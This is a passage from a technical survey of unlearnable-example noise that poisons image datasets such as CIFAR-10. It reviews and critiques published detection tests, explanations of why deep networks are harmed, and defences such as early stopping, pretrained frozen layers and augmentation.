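In a related experiment, researchers trained networks on seven poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and then showed them the noise on a plain grey background, which shifts every value by the same amount. All seven networks named the right class every time. When the researchers instead changed each value of the noise by a random amount of up to 32/255, accuracy stayed at 99.98% for class-wise error-minimising noise but fell to 15.24% for NTGA and 12.65% for autoregressive noise. The test therefore depends on the shift being uniform, and much smaller random noise would make it miss some types of poisoning.

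### Results by type of noise

The table gives the results on fully poisoned CIFAR-10 in percent. Bold marks scores of 70% or less, for which the test classifies the dataset as clean. Hypocritical noise is designed to make adversarially trained models less robust, and adversarially inducing noise is meant to defeat adversarial training. Ren, Xu and colleagues proposed transferable noise.

| CIFAR-10 with | Linear | Two-layer | Shift by −0.5 | Shift by +0.5 |
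|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | **46.53** | **57.33** | **49.08** | **42.12** |
| Random class-wise | 100.0 | 99.13 | 100.0 | 99.84 |
| Region-16 | 99.87 | 99.98 | 99.98 | 99.64 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 99.99 | 99.77 | 97.85 | 100.0 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 100.0 | 99.66 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Error-maximising | 80.48 | 98.52 | 99.96 | 99.20 |
| RobustEM | 78.49 | 99.41 | 99.10 | 99.40 |
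| NTGA | 97.39 | 99.13 | 90.82 | 95.26 |
| Autoregressive | **46.96** | 96.75 | 90.96 | 99.98 |
| Hypocritical | 77.48 | 99.66 | 98.10 | 94.06 |
| Adversarially inducing | **53.37** | 98.94 | 86.25 | 75.48 |
| Transferable | 100.0 | 78.85 | 99.92 | 99.37 |
| Contrastive | **47.49** | **56.87** | 81.31 | 78.28 |
| Convolutional | 97.89 | 80.40 | **13.62** | **25.08** |
| One-pixel | 99.94 | 99.78 | 98.66 | 85.13 |

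(Another table in the same paper gives slightly different figures for error-maximising noise, 82.48% for the linear classifier and 97.52% for the two-layer network.)

Zhu, Yu and Gao claim that the two-layer network and the downward shift each detect every type of noise, but their own results contradict this. Contrastive noise scores 56.87% on the two-layer test, slightly below clean images, so no threshold could catch it without also flagging clean CIFAR-10. This noise is optimised against a form of learning that uses no labels, which may make it harder for a simple network to connect with the classes. Convolutional noise goes undetected by both versions of the shift test. Its class information lies in how a filter has altered the picture, so spoiling the picture probably spoils the signal too.

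When one test misses either of these two types, the other catches it. The two-layer test and the downward shift together detect every type in the table if the trainer treats the dataset as poisoned when either score exceeds 70%. The weaker claim that the two tests together find all the noise Zhu, Yu and Gao tried is therefore correct.

A trainer who looked only for high scores would also overlook the 13.62% in the convolutional row. That score is close to guessing and far below the 49.08% for clean images, so it would be a reason to investigate. The trainer would need a clean dataset for comparison, because a hard but harmless dataset could score just as low.

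The two-layer test also has the widest margins on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where the researchers tried six types of noise. The lowest score for a poisoned dataset was 83.34% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.52% for clean images, and 97.21% on TinyImageNet, compared with 7.24%. The upward shift narrowly missed RobustEM on TinyImageNet, at 68.59%.

### How far to trust the threshold

Zhu, Yu and Gao counted each test's errors at thresholds from 10% to 90%. Their results cover 30 poisoned datasets, 18 of them versions of CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives the number of clean datasets the test flagged, followed by the number of poisoned ones it missed.

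| Test | Threshold 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 / 1 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 6 |
| Two-layer | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Shift by −0.5 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Shift by +0.5 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |

(The published counts for 80% and 90% don't quite match the scores they summarise, so the table stops at 70%.)

The counts of missed datasets are reasonably informative, but the false-alarm counts are not, because only three clean datasets were tested: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Even a test that wrongly flagged 60% of clean datasets would have about a 6% chance of raising no false alarms on three of them. The three are also much alike, all made up of small photographs of everyday objects and animals. And the researchers could see these datasets' scores when they recommended the 70% cutoff.

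MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, would almost certainly set off a false alarm. A linear classifier is well known to get roughly nine in ten of its digits right, well above the threshold. Two-layer networks do better. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) paired MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 pictures and found that the features a two-layer network had learned were enough to identify the digits almost perfectly.

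The shift test would probably fail on MNIST as well. The digits are nearly white on a black background, so an upward shift makes them white on grey, and a downward shift makes them grey on black. Both shifts preserve the digit's shape, and a network that learned that shape should also recognise the unshifted digits.

High-resolution photographs cause false alarms in the linear test for a different reason. Each has more pixel values than there are images in the dataset, which by Cover's result lets a linear model fit the labels even without poisoning. More generally, a high score means only that something simple in the images predicts the labels. This could be noise added by the publisher, an easy task, or an accident of collection, such as a different camera for each class.

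A trainer with a few trustworthy images can check more directly by testing the trained model on them. Given 100 clean, correctly labelled images, a model that has learned only the noise will typically get between 5 and 30 right, even though its held-out accuracy on the collected data is close to 100%. This check needs no threshold tuned on CIFAR-10. Poor results could also mean that the new images differ innocently from the collected ones, but the trainer would at least know not to rely on the model. The tests of Zhu, Yu and Gao are most useful to someone who has no such images or wants a warning before full training.

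### Noise that came after the tests

These results all cover noise that existed by 2023, and later designs differ in how likely the tests are to catch them. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) make noise using only a linear classifier. They train the classifier on the images, then look for noise that lets it predict the label from the noise alone and makes its predictions about what remains of the picture as uncertain as possible. The first goal gets 90% of the weight. The noise takes less than a minute to compute for CIFAR-10 and lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images to 12.77%. The linear test ought to flag this noise, since it is designed to let a linear classifier predict the labels.

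The result is harder to predict for the noise that Zhu, Miao and colleagues proposed in 2026. Their method gives images of the same class similar internal features in a deep network. Those features can depend on the pixel values in complicated ways, so we can't tell from the design alone whether a linear or two-layer network could learn the pattern.

A deep network's behaviour after training may also indicate poisoning. Liu and colleagues report that unlearnable examples make deep networks behave more like linear ones, even when the publisher did not intend this. Zhu, Yu and Gao had measured the same effect by blending two images and comparing the network's output for the blend with the same blend of its outputs for the separate images. For a linear model, the two would be equal. The mean squared difference was 0.0189 after training on clean CIFAR-10 and 0.0002 after training on images with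 class-wise error-minimising noise. The gap is large, but it was measured on only one type of noise, and a test based on it would need its own threshold.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and Gallagher (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, give a theoretical argument that effective poisoning of a dataset can always be detected, and they propose a statistical procedure, the Conformal Separability Test. Their argument concerns data poisoning in general. Even if it holds for unlearnable examples, it doesn't show that a fixed threshold on a two-layer network is the right way to find them, and the contrastive and convolutional results show that such a test can fail.

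### Partly poisoned datasets

A dataset scraped from many sources usually contains both clean and altered images. Zhu, Yu and Gao ran the downward shift test on CIFAR-10 with noise on only some of the images. Clean CIFAR-10 scores 49.08% on this test. Bold again marks the datasets that the test would classify as clean.

| Share of images with noise | Random class-wise | Region-16 | Error-minimising, sample-wise | Error-minimising, class-wise | RobustEM |
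|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100.0 | 99.98 | 97.85 | 100.0 | 99.10 |
| 80% | 86.24 | 87.15 | 85.06 | 85.38 | 86.71 |
| 60% | 77.53 | 78.77 | 73.66 | 75.18 | 73.06 |
| 40% | **65.92** | 70.53 | 71.59 | **62.07** | **60.92** |
| 20% | **53.07** | **57.90** | 70.73 | **53.44** | **51.52** |

The test catches all five types when at least 60% of the images carry noise. A simple calculation gives nearly the same limit. Suppose the network classifies every held-out image with noise correctly and gets 49.08% of the others right, as it would on a clean dataset. If $p$ is the share of images with noise, the score is

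$$100\,p+49.08\,(1-p),$$

which exceeds 70 only when $p$ is above about 41%. Most measured scores are a few points lower than this formula gives, probably because the network has fewer examples of each kind to learn from.

The result for sample-wise error-minimising noise at 20% is an odd exception. To reach 70.73%, the network must have classified at least 63% of the clean held-out images correctly, 14 points more than when the whole dataset was clean. Nothing in the method explains this, and only repeated runs would show whether the result is reliable.

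Lowering the threshold helps only a little. At a 20% share, RobustEM scores less than three points above clean CIFAR-10, while the clean scores of the three datasets differ by much more.

Missing a small share of poisoned images matters little to a trainer who only cares about the final model's accuracy. *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports results for models trained without any defence on partly poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Averaged over five types of noise, test accuracy was 91.78% with 60% of the images poisoned and 87.47% with 80%. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that noise on part of a dataset cannot lower test accuracy by much. The shift test therefore becomes unreliable at roughly the point where too few images are poisoned to lower accuracy seriously. Finding the poisoned images can still be worthwhile, because the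 trainer gets little or nothing out of them and may have paid to collect them.

### Finding the individual images

Yu, Zheng and colleagues say their method, Iterative Filtering, is the first to identify individual unlearnable images. It relies on networks learning the added noise faster than the pictures. They mixed equal numbers of clean and altered CIFAR-10 images, trained a network on a random half of the mixture and tested it on the rest. For error-minimising and one-pixel noise, accuracy on unseen altered images approached 100% within a few passes over the data, while accuracy on clean images rose slowly. If training stops early, the images the network misclassifies are therefore mostly clean.

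The method repeats this step and keeps the images it has sorted out, giving them new labels. With ten classes, it works as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a new network on one of them, stopping early.
2. Classify the other half. Treat every image that the network gets wrong as clean and add ten to its class number, so that a clean-looking image of class 3 moves to class 13.
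3. Put all the images back together, split them again and train another new network, now with twenty classes.
4. After several rounds, check the relabelled images once for mistakes. A network trained on the remaining images classifies them, and any that it assigns to their original class get their old label back.
5. Stop when a round relabels fewer than 2% of the images. The method reports those still in the first ten classes as unlearnable.

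The extra classes make the clean images easier to separate. Once the network has seen clean images of class 3 under the label 13, it tends to label other clean images of class 3 as 13 too, which doesn't match their current label. It still gives altered images their original labels because the noise still predicts those labels. Removing the extra classes lowered average accuracy for error-minimising noise from 94.3% to 85.3%. The other refinements contribute less. With 40% of the images poisoned, the full method reached 88.9%, while versions without early stopping or without the check for mistakes reached 96.5% and 94.5%.

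The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the method correctly classifies as clean or altered. The first row gives the score for labelling every image as whichever kind is more common. Yu, Zhang and colleagues built the synthetic separable noise from random points in 2021.

| Share of images with noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every image | 80.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
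| Error-minimising | 83.3 | 88.9 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| One-pixel | 91.1 | 92.9 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| Synthetic separable | 79.3 | 80.2 | 94.0 | 96.1 |
| RobustEM | 79.4 | 82.2 | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Autoregressive | 78.7 | 60.0 | 40.8 | 82.4 |

The method works well when most images carry noise, except for autoregressive noise, which it hardly detects. When 60% of the images carry autoregressive noise, its accuracy is 40.8%, about the same as calling every image clean. When 20% of the images carry noise, calling every image clean would be more accurate than the method for three of the five noise types.

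The error rates that Yu, Zheng and colleagues report make detection look better than it is when only a small share of the images is altered. They define one rate as the share of clean images that the method flags and the other as the share of altered images that it misses. For error-minimising noise at a 20% share, they report 5.7% and 17.1%, which would imply an accuracy of about 92%, but the same row gives 83.3%. The numbers fit if 5.7% is the share of flagged images that are clean and 17.1% is the share of unflagged images that are altered. On that reading, the method found only about one in six altered images at a 20% share, compared with about 72% at 40% and 97% at 60%.

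For comparison, they tried Deep k-NN and TeCo, two existing methods for detecting backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a trigger that later makes the model give a chosen answer. Averaged over all the CIFAR-10 experiments, Deep k-NN sorted 56.1% of the images correctly and TeCo 50.4%, compared with 84.5% for Iterative Filtering. Both backdoor methods did worse than giving the same answer for every image, which would average 70%.

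Iterative Filtering did better on the 100-class subset of ImageNet, with accuracies between 88.8% and 93.0% even with a 20% share of poisoned images. But the researchers didn't test RobustEM and autoregressive noise on this subset, the two types the method handled worst on CIFAR-10. They also tested no share below 20%, so their experiments don't show how many images the method would wrongly flag in a dataset with no noise. Some clean images are very easy to classify, and these could stay in the first ten classes until the filtering ends.

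Detection lets a trainer clean only the images flagged as poisoned. Yu, Zheng and colleagues cleaned images with a diffusion model, a network that removes the publisher's noise by adding random noise and then reconstructing the picture. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, cleaning only the flagged images raised average test accuracy from 87.47% to 90.61%. Cleaning every image lowered it to 85.91%, mainly because the diffusion model did badly on one-pixel noise, where test accuracy was 70.39%. With 60% poisoned, cleaning the flagged images raised accuracy by only 0.39 points.

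## Which networks the noise harms

A network can reveal the noise without losing accuracy because of it. The detection tests exposed the noise because a two-layer network could fit almost every poisoned version of CIFAR-10. Someone training a model for use cares more about its accuracy on clean images. The noise lowers that accuracy most in deep networks and often only slightly in shallow ones.

The table compares the two properties, in percent. The training accuracies come from Zhu, Yu and Gao's detection test. The test accuracies come from Zhu, Miao and colleagues, who trained networks on the same kinds of noise and tested them on clean images.

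| CIFAR-10 with | Two-layer, training accuracy | Two-layer, test accuracy | ResNet-18, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 57.33 | 56.15 | 94.45 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 99.77 | 32.50 | 24.17 |
| RobustEM | 99.41 | 47.37 | 22.94 |
| NTGA | 99.13 | 39.34 | 23.11 |
| Error-maximising | 98.52 | 55.78 | 11.21 |
| Autoregressive | 96.75 | 56.75 | 17.41 |
| Transferable | 78.85 | 48.75 | 11.25 |

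Autoregressive noise lowers the ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images by 77 points but does not lower the two-layer network's. For all nine kinds of noise that Zhu, Miao and colleagues tried, the two-layer network classified clean images more accurately than the ResNet-18, although it is 38 points less accurate when both train on clean data. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from 1998, was more accurate than either after training with autoregressive noise, reaching 73.33%, compared with 80.68% after clean training.

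The two groups used different initial learning rates, 0.01 and 0.5, so the two-layer network that kept its accuracy may not have fitted the noise as closely as the one in the detection test. Some noise also substantially harms shallow networks. The method that treats the contest as a Stackelberg game lowers the two-layer network's accuracy to 22.08%.

### Five deep networks

Zhu, Yu and Gao compared five deeper networks: VGG-16, ResNet-18, WRN-34-10 (a deeper and wider relative of ResNet-18), DenseNet-121, and ViT (a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches). Each cell gives two test accuracies in percent. The first is the final accuracy after 100 passes over the data, starting from a learning rate of 0.1. The second is the highest accuracy reached at any point in four runs, which started from learning rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

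| CIFAR-10 with | ViT | DenseNet-121 | WRN-34-10 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random class-wise | 55.71 / 58.10 | 80.63 / 80.78 | 9.95 / 81.84 | 11.02 / 79.30 | 10.32 / 69.47 |
| Region-4 | 21.79 / 30.13 | 23.59 / 34.15 | 19.43 / 34.09 | 13.90 / 32.06 | 10.69 / 35.48 |
| Region-16 | 21.43 / 31.00 | 20.90 / 44.67 | 10.12 / 39.64 | 19.86 / 35.81 | 10.84 / 31.29 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 10.35 / 56.64 | 10.05 / 47.81 | 10.10 / 35.84 | 10.09 / 40.80 | 9.43 / 45.20 |
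| Error-minimising, class-wise | 26.22 / 63.42 | 11.61 / 48.37 | 10.31 / 38.04 | 10.01 / 49.03 | 10.00 / 51.24 |
| Error-maximising | 64.15 / 64.21 | 39.77 / 68.28 | 8.39 / 50.70 | 7.19 / 62.03 | 8.21 / 62.40 |
| NTGA | 30.66 / 54.11 | 36.23 / 48.24 | 13.58 / 44.70 | 11.23 / 45.01 | 10.82 / 46.75 |
| Autoregressive | 45.97 / 67.30 | 82.51 / 82.65 | 16.51 / 66.23 | 17.18 / 65.70 | 14.29 / 67.34 |
| RobustEM | 19.17 / 50.08 | 27.94 / 48.55 | 21.56 / 38.08 | 25.30 / 41.53 | 24.25 / 45.39 |

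A ResNet-18 trained on data with random class-wise noise reaches 11.02% accuracy, while a DenseNet-121 trained on the same kind of data, with the same cropping and mirroring, reaches 80.63%. Linear separability is a property of the dataset alone, so it can't explain this difference.

The DenseNet's resistance also varies between experiments. With autoregressive noise, it reached 82.51% here but only 16.50% in the experiments of Zhu, Miao and colleagues, who started from a learning rate of 0.5 and trained for 200 passes. Sample-wise error-minimising noise left the ViT at 10.35% in one study and 27.35% in the other. On CIFAR-100, random class-wise noise left a ResNet-18 at 53.59% and the similar WRN-34-10 at 2.42%. A publisher who tests noise on one network with one training recipe therefore learns rather little about the results another trainer will get.

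### The early peak and what early stopping can recover

Most of the networks reached much higher accuracy at some point in the four runs than at the end of the standard run, which starts from a learning rate of 0.1. With random class-wise noise, the ResNet-18's highest accuracy in any run was 79.30%, while the standard run ended at about chance. Zhu, Yu and Gao plotted accuracy during training for several noises. At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001, training accuracy quickly rose to 100%, while accuracy on clean images rose slightly, if at all, and soon fell back. At 0.0001, accuracy on clean images peaked much higher, even though that rate is too small for the network to converge on clean CIFAR-10.

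The likely reason is that the first updates strengthen the network's response to anything that correlates with the label, including broad image features such as the blue background behind many ships and aeroplanes. Once the noise alone predicts the labels, the training loss is close to zero and the response to image features is strengthened little further. The remaining updates mostly strengthen the response to noise, and that response is arbitrary on a clean image. A small learning rate spreads this process over many more updates. At a rate of 0.1, the network may pass its peak accuracy on clean images during the first epoch, before anyone measures it.

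A trainer would ordinarily use early stopping, keeping the version of the network with the best held-out accuracy. With poisoned data this picks the wrong version, because held-out accuracy keeps rising as the network comes to rely on the noise. The "highest" figures in the table are the best of many versions, chosen by accuracy on clean test images, so they are an upper limit on what early stopping could achieve with those four learning rates. A trainer without clean images could fix a stopping point in advance, such as a certain training accuracy, but the best point depends on the noise and the network. Zhu, Yu and Gao did not test such a rule.

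A sample of 100 clean labelled images would help in choosing when to stop training. Accuracy measured on it is typically within about five points of the true accuracy, close enough to tell a network at 40% from one at 10%. But even perfect stopping recovers little accuracy against the more effective noises. With sample-wise error-minimising noise, the ResNet-18's best result was 40.80%, about the same as the 39.13% that a linear classifier trained on clean images gets on the test set. Early stopping is a serious countermeasure only against random class-wise, autoregressive and perhaps error-maximising noise.

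### Mutual information between clean and altered features

Since separability can't explain differences between networks, an explanation needs to involve the network. Zhu, Miao and colleagues propose one. Let $g$ be the whole network except its last, linear layer, so that $g(x)$ is the list of features from which the last layer picks a class. They compare the features of a clean image, $Z=g(X)$, with those of its altered copy, $Z'=g(X')$, using mutual information:

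$$I(Z,Z')=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Z,Z')}{p(Z)\,p(Z')}\right].$$

This is zero if the two are unrelated and grows as one tells more about the other. Their claim is that unlearnable examples work by reducing it. Nobody can calculate it exactly for hundreds of features, so they estimate a simpler quantity, sliced mutual information:

1. Take the clean and altered features of the images in one class.
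2. Project the clean features onto one random direction and the altered features onto another, so that each image gives a pair of numbers.
3. Sort the pairs into a grid of 100 by 100 cells and compute the mutual information from the counts.
4. Average over 2,000 such projections, then over the classes.

The results are better used to compare noises than to measure amounts of information. A class has at most 5,000 training images for 10,000 cells, so even unrelated features would score above zero. Also, exact mutual information can't rise as a network processes its input, but the estimate for clean images is 0.668 for a linear classifier and 0.758 for VGG-11. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends.

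The table lists the results for a ResNet-18, from the highest mutual information to the lowest.

| CIFAR-10 with | Mutual information | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.712 | 94.45 |
| Random | 0.675 | 94.11 |
| Error-minimising | 0.640 | 24.17 |
| RobustEM | 0.629 | 22.94 |
| NTGA | 0.613 | 23.11 |
| Transferable | 0.609 | 11.25 |
| Game-theoretic | 0.590 | 12.04 |
| Error-maximising | 0.587 | 11.21 |
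| Stable error-minimising | 0.575 | 14.78 |
| Autoregressive | 0.562 | 17.41 |
| Zhu, Miao and colleagues' own | 0.497 | 9.95 |

Zhu, Miao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.78 between the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy, compared with 0.28 for the linear separability of the altered images. Only the 0.78 includes harmless random noise, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Without it, the correlation is 0.70. If their own noise is also excluded, because they designed it to lower mutual information, the correlation is 0.57, compared with 0.02 for separability on the same eight noises. With eight points, a correlation of 0.57 would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

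They also changed the mutual information directly, which gives stronger evidence. They added a term to the publisher's objective that lowers it and left the rest of the method unchanged. For error-minimising noise, the estimated mutual information fell from 0.640 to 0.534, and the ResNet-18's test accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. For error-maximising noise, accuracy had little room to fall and went from 11.21% to 10.01%.

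### Why depth makes a difference

This measure also changes with depth. The next table shows accuracy after clean training, then accuracy and the fall in mutual information for error-minimising noise and for the noise that Zhu, Miao and colleagues designed.

| Network | Clean data (%) | Error-minimising (%) | Fall in mutual information | Their own noise (%) | Fall in mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
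| Linear | 39.13 | 32.09 | 0.037 | 36.60 | 0.038 |
| Two-layer | 56.15 | 32.50 | 0.045 | 17.82 | 0.058 |
| Three-layer | 62.41 | 29.63 | 0.048 | 11.43 | 0.069 |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68 | 26.30 | 0.058 | 10.01 | 0.133 |
| VGG-11 | 91.44 | 26.34 | 0.072 | 10.98 | 0.159 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45 | 24.17 | 0.072 | 9.95 | 0.215 |

A linear classifier has only one layer, so its features are the pixel values. The noise changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, so the clean and altered features stay closely related whatever the classifier learns. A deep network can amplify a small difference from layer to layer until the clean and altered features have little in common.

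Depth beyond ResNet-18 hardly matters. With error-minimising noise, ResNet-152 reaches 23.32% accuracy, compared with 24.17% for ResNet-18. Its gap to clean training is two points larger, but more than half of that comes from its higher accuracy when trained on clean data. The large differences in the table could come from depth or from whether a network is fully connected or convolutional, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

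Similar falls in mutual information can also come with very different losses in accuracy. Error-minimising noise lowers the estimate by 0.073 under adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, and by about as much under ordinary training. Accuracy falls by 0.53 points under adversarial training and by 70.28 points under ordinary training. The measure is therefore only useful for comparing results within one training method.

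### The theorem behind the new noise

To make noise that lowers mutual information, Zhu, Miao and colleagues look for an upper bound that is easier to optimise. Their Theorem 5.1 assumes that the altered features of each class $y$ nearly follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma_y$. "Nearly" means that the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true distribution from the Gaussian, a measure of how far the two differ, is at most some $\varepsilon<1$. With $m$ features, the proof gives

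$$I(Z,Z')\le\tfrac m2\log(2\pi e)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_y\log\det\Sigma_y-H(Z'\mid Z)+\mathbb{E}_y\,C_y\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

The printed theorem has a plus sign before the third term, but the proof gives a minus. $H(Z'\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the altered features once the clean ones are known, and $C_y$ depends on the smallest and largest probability density of the features. The second term is small when the altered images of a class have similar features, so the new noise makes those features similar.

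The Gaussian assumption fails for the standard ResNet-18, the network used in most of the experiments. Its features come out of a ReLU, so they are never negative, whereas a Gaussian always gives some probability to negative values. The divergence is therefore infinite. Zhu, Miao and colleagues argue that normalisation layers make features roughly Gaussian and that the method doesn't need the assumption to hold exactly.

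They also treat $H(Z'\mid Z)$ as constant once the publisher's method and the training algorithm are fixed, but it can change as the publisher adjusts the noise. If the noise halves every altered feature, the second term falls by $m\log 2$, but so does $H(Z'\mid Z)$, and the mutual information stays the same. Moving features closer together is therefore not enough to reduce the mutual information. Their experiments are consistent with this. Noise that only reduces the distances between features leaves a ResNet-18 at 51.65%, while noise that only aligns their directions brings it to 10.09%. The theorem is best taken as the motivation for a method that works for partly different reasons.

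### Shortcut or loss of information?

Zhu, Miao and colleagues offer their account as an alternative to the view that the noise is a linear shortcut. They point out that linear classifiers trained on poisoned images still reach 32% to 37% accuracy on clean images, close to the 39.13% they reach after clean training. If a linear shortcut were the whole explanation, a linear classifier should lose at least as much accuracy as a deep network.

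This objection is weaker than it looks, because the training used random cropping and mirroring, which prevent a linear classifier from using much of the noise. A fairer test would leave out the augmentation, check that the classifier has fitted the noise, and measure accuracy on clean images. A linear classifier might still keep some accuracy, because its score is a sum over pixel values, and whatever it has learned about the picture contributes to that sum alongside the noise. In a deep network, later layers only receive what earlier layers pass on, so if the early filters respond mainly to noise, the information about the picture may be lost altogether.

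The mutual-information account has the opposite problem, because it nearly restates the harm it is meant to explain. A network that classifies altered images perfectly and clean ones at random must have different features for the two, so mutual information and accuracy must be linked to some degree. Measuring mutual information also requires a trained network and clean copies of the images, which a publisher has but a trainer doesn't.

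The two accounts are compatible. The noise gives the network an easy pattern to learn, and the more the network relies on that pattern, the more its features for clean and altered images differ. The noise with the lowest mutual information also fits the shortcut view, because a linear classifier reaches 99.91% training accuracy on it.

### Networks that start from pretrained weights

All these networks started from random weights. In practice, a trainer often takes a network already trained on another dataset and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the new images. The trainer may also freeze some layers, keeping their weights fixed. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (May 2026) took a pretrained ResNet-18, froze some of its four blocks of layers and trained the rest on poisoned CIFAR-10. The table gives the percent accuracy on clean test images.

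| CIFAR-10 with | From scratch | Last two blocks frozen | First block frozen | First two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 93.40 | 93.42 | 95.21 | 90.54 |
| Error-minimising | 18.47 | 43.15 | 55.48 | 64.93 |
| NTGA | 11.83 | 14.57 | 29.34 | 67.12 |
| RobustEM | 17.25 | 24.83 | 29.38 | 45.76 |
| Autoregressive | 13.91 | 12.41 | 33.61 | 79.27 |

Freezing the first two blocks lowers accuracy on clean data by about three points but recovers much of the accuracy lost to the noise, most of all for autoregressive noise. Freezing the last two helps much less. The paper labels the first column as training without frozen layers, but the column's figures for poisoned data are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for training from scratch. The experiment therefore doesn't cover fine-tuning all the pretrained weights, which is common practice.

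The researchers' explanation is that early layers trained on natural photographs filter out the noise. Most of a photograph's energy is in broad, smooth variations, while the noise is relatively stronger in fine detail. In a network with frozen early layers, the features of clean and altered images had a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two stages, whereas in a network trained from scratch on the poisoned images, the similarity fell steadily with depth. This fits the idea that the noise does harm only if the network can learn to amplify it. It also suggests that region noise, with its large blocks of colour, would get through frozen layers more easily, but the researchers didn't test that.

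They tested the filter by strengthening it. During pretraining on CIFAR-100, they attached small extra classifiers to the early layers, so those layers had to pick out features useful for recognising objects. With these weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise rose from 57.71% to 72.04%. A stronger version of the same pretraining raised it to 80.57%.

A publisher can respond by making the noise with a pretrained source model. The best such noise held accuracy to about 28% when the publisher and trainer used the same ImageNet weights, but accuracy rose to 45% or more when the trainer's weights came from a different training run or dataset. However, *When Priors Backfire* (2026), which appeared two months earlier, claims that its proposed noise, BAIT, reliably counters pretrained networks. BAIT is also made with an ImageNet-pretrained source model, and the paper's tests include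 networks pretrained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs.

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* proposes noise, called Shallow Semantic Camouflage, that is designed to pass through the filter. As in the min-min method, the publisher alternates between training a source model and adjusting the noise. While the source model trains, an added penalty keeps the correlations between the channels of its early layers close to those that a frozen reference network produces for the clean image. The resulting noise is meant to resemble ordinary image content in the early layers and mislead only the later ones.

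This noise limits an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with frozen early layers to 32.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.88% for the best older noise in the comparison and 65.19% for error-minimising noise. On CIFAR-100, accuracy is 24.39% with this noise and 40.66% with the best older one. The noise is less effective against a pretrained VGG-11, which reaches 42.17% on CIFAR-10, and against the strongest version of the special pretraining, which reaches 55.29%. A trainer would still reject a model with 33% accuracy, but a model trained from scratch on data with the same noise reaches 12.34%, so pretrained early layers recover part of the lost accuracy even when the noise is designed to get past them.

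## Augmentation, compression and other image transformations as defences

A trainer who has no pretrained network to filter out the noise can alter the images instead. Compression changes each image once, before training, while augmentation changes it again on every pass. Either helps only if it damages the noise more than the picture.

### Why ordinary augmentation leaves the noise usable

Most of the experiments described so far included random cropping and mirroring, but the deep networks still learned the noise, because a filter that slides across the image can detect a pattern that has moved by a few pixels.

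Trainers often add one of three stronger augmentations. Cutout blanks out a random square. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. If both images carry noise, the blend is

$$\lambda(x_i+\delta_i)+(1-\lambda)(x_j+\delta_j)=\big[\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j\big]+\big[\lambda\delta_i+(1-\lambda)\delta_j\big].$$

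Mixup weakens the noise but mixes it in the same proportions as the labels, so a network can still predict the mixed label from the noise alone. CutMix has a similar weakness because each piece of an image keeps its noise. Cutout leaves most of the image untouched, and most noises repeat the same class information across the whole image, so a network can usually still predict the class from the noise that remains.

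Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested all three with a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy on clean test images in percent.

| CIFAR-10 with | No extra augmentation | Cutout | CutMix | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 94.66 | 95.10 | 95.50 | 95.01 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 10.16 | 20.63 | 26.19 | 32.83 |
| Synthetic separable | 13.54 | 19.87 | 20.89 | 26.99 |
| Autoregressive | 11.75 | 12.36 | 18.02 | 14.59 |
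| One-pixel | 15.56 | 61.68 | 76.40 | 33.13 |

One-pixel noise is the exception because its signal is in a single pixel of each image. Cutout on CIFAR-10 usually blanks a square of 16 by 16 pixels, which covers any given pixel in up to a quarter of the images. In those images, the network can only predict the label from the picture itself. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another. The rectangle may cover the second image's marked pixel without containing the first's, so the mixed image often has a signal for only one of its two classes. Mixup weakens both signals without removing either, and it recovers much less accuracy.

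*Learning the Unlearnable* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested the same three augmentations on sample-wise noise. Mixup raised accuracy from 21.21% to 58.51% for error-minimising noise and from 17.78% to 41.52% for synthetic separable noise. No other combination of noise and augmentation exceeded 36%. Mixup may do better here than in the table because a faint pattern is harder to recognise when it varies from image to image.

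### Greyscale and JPEG compression

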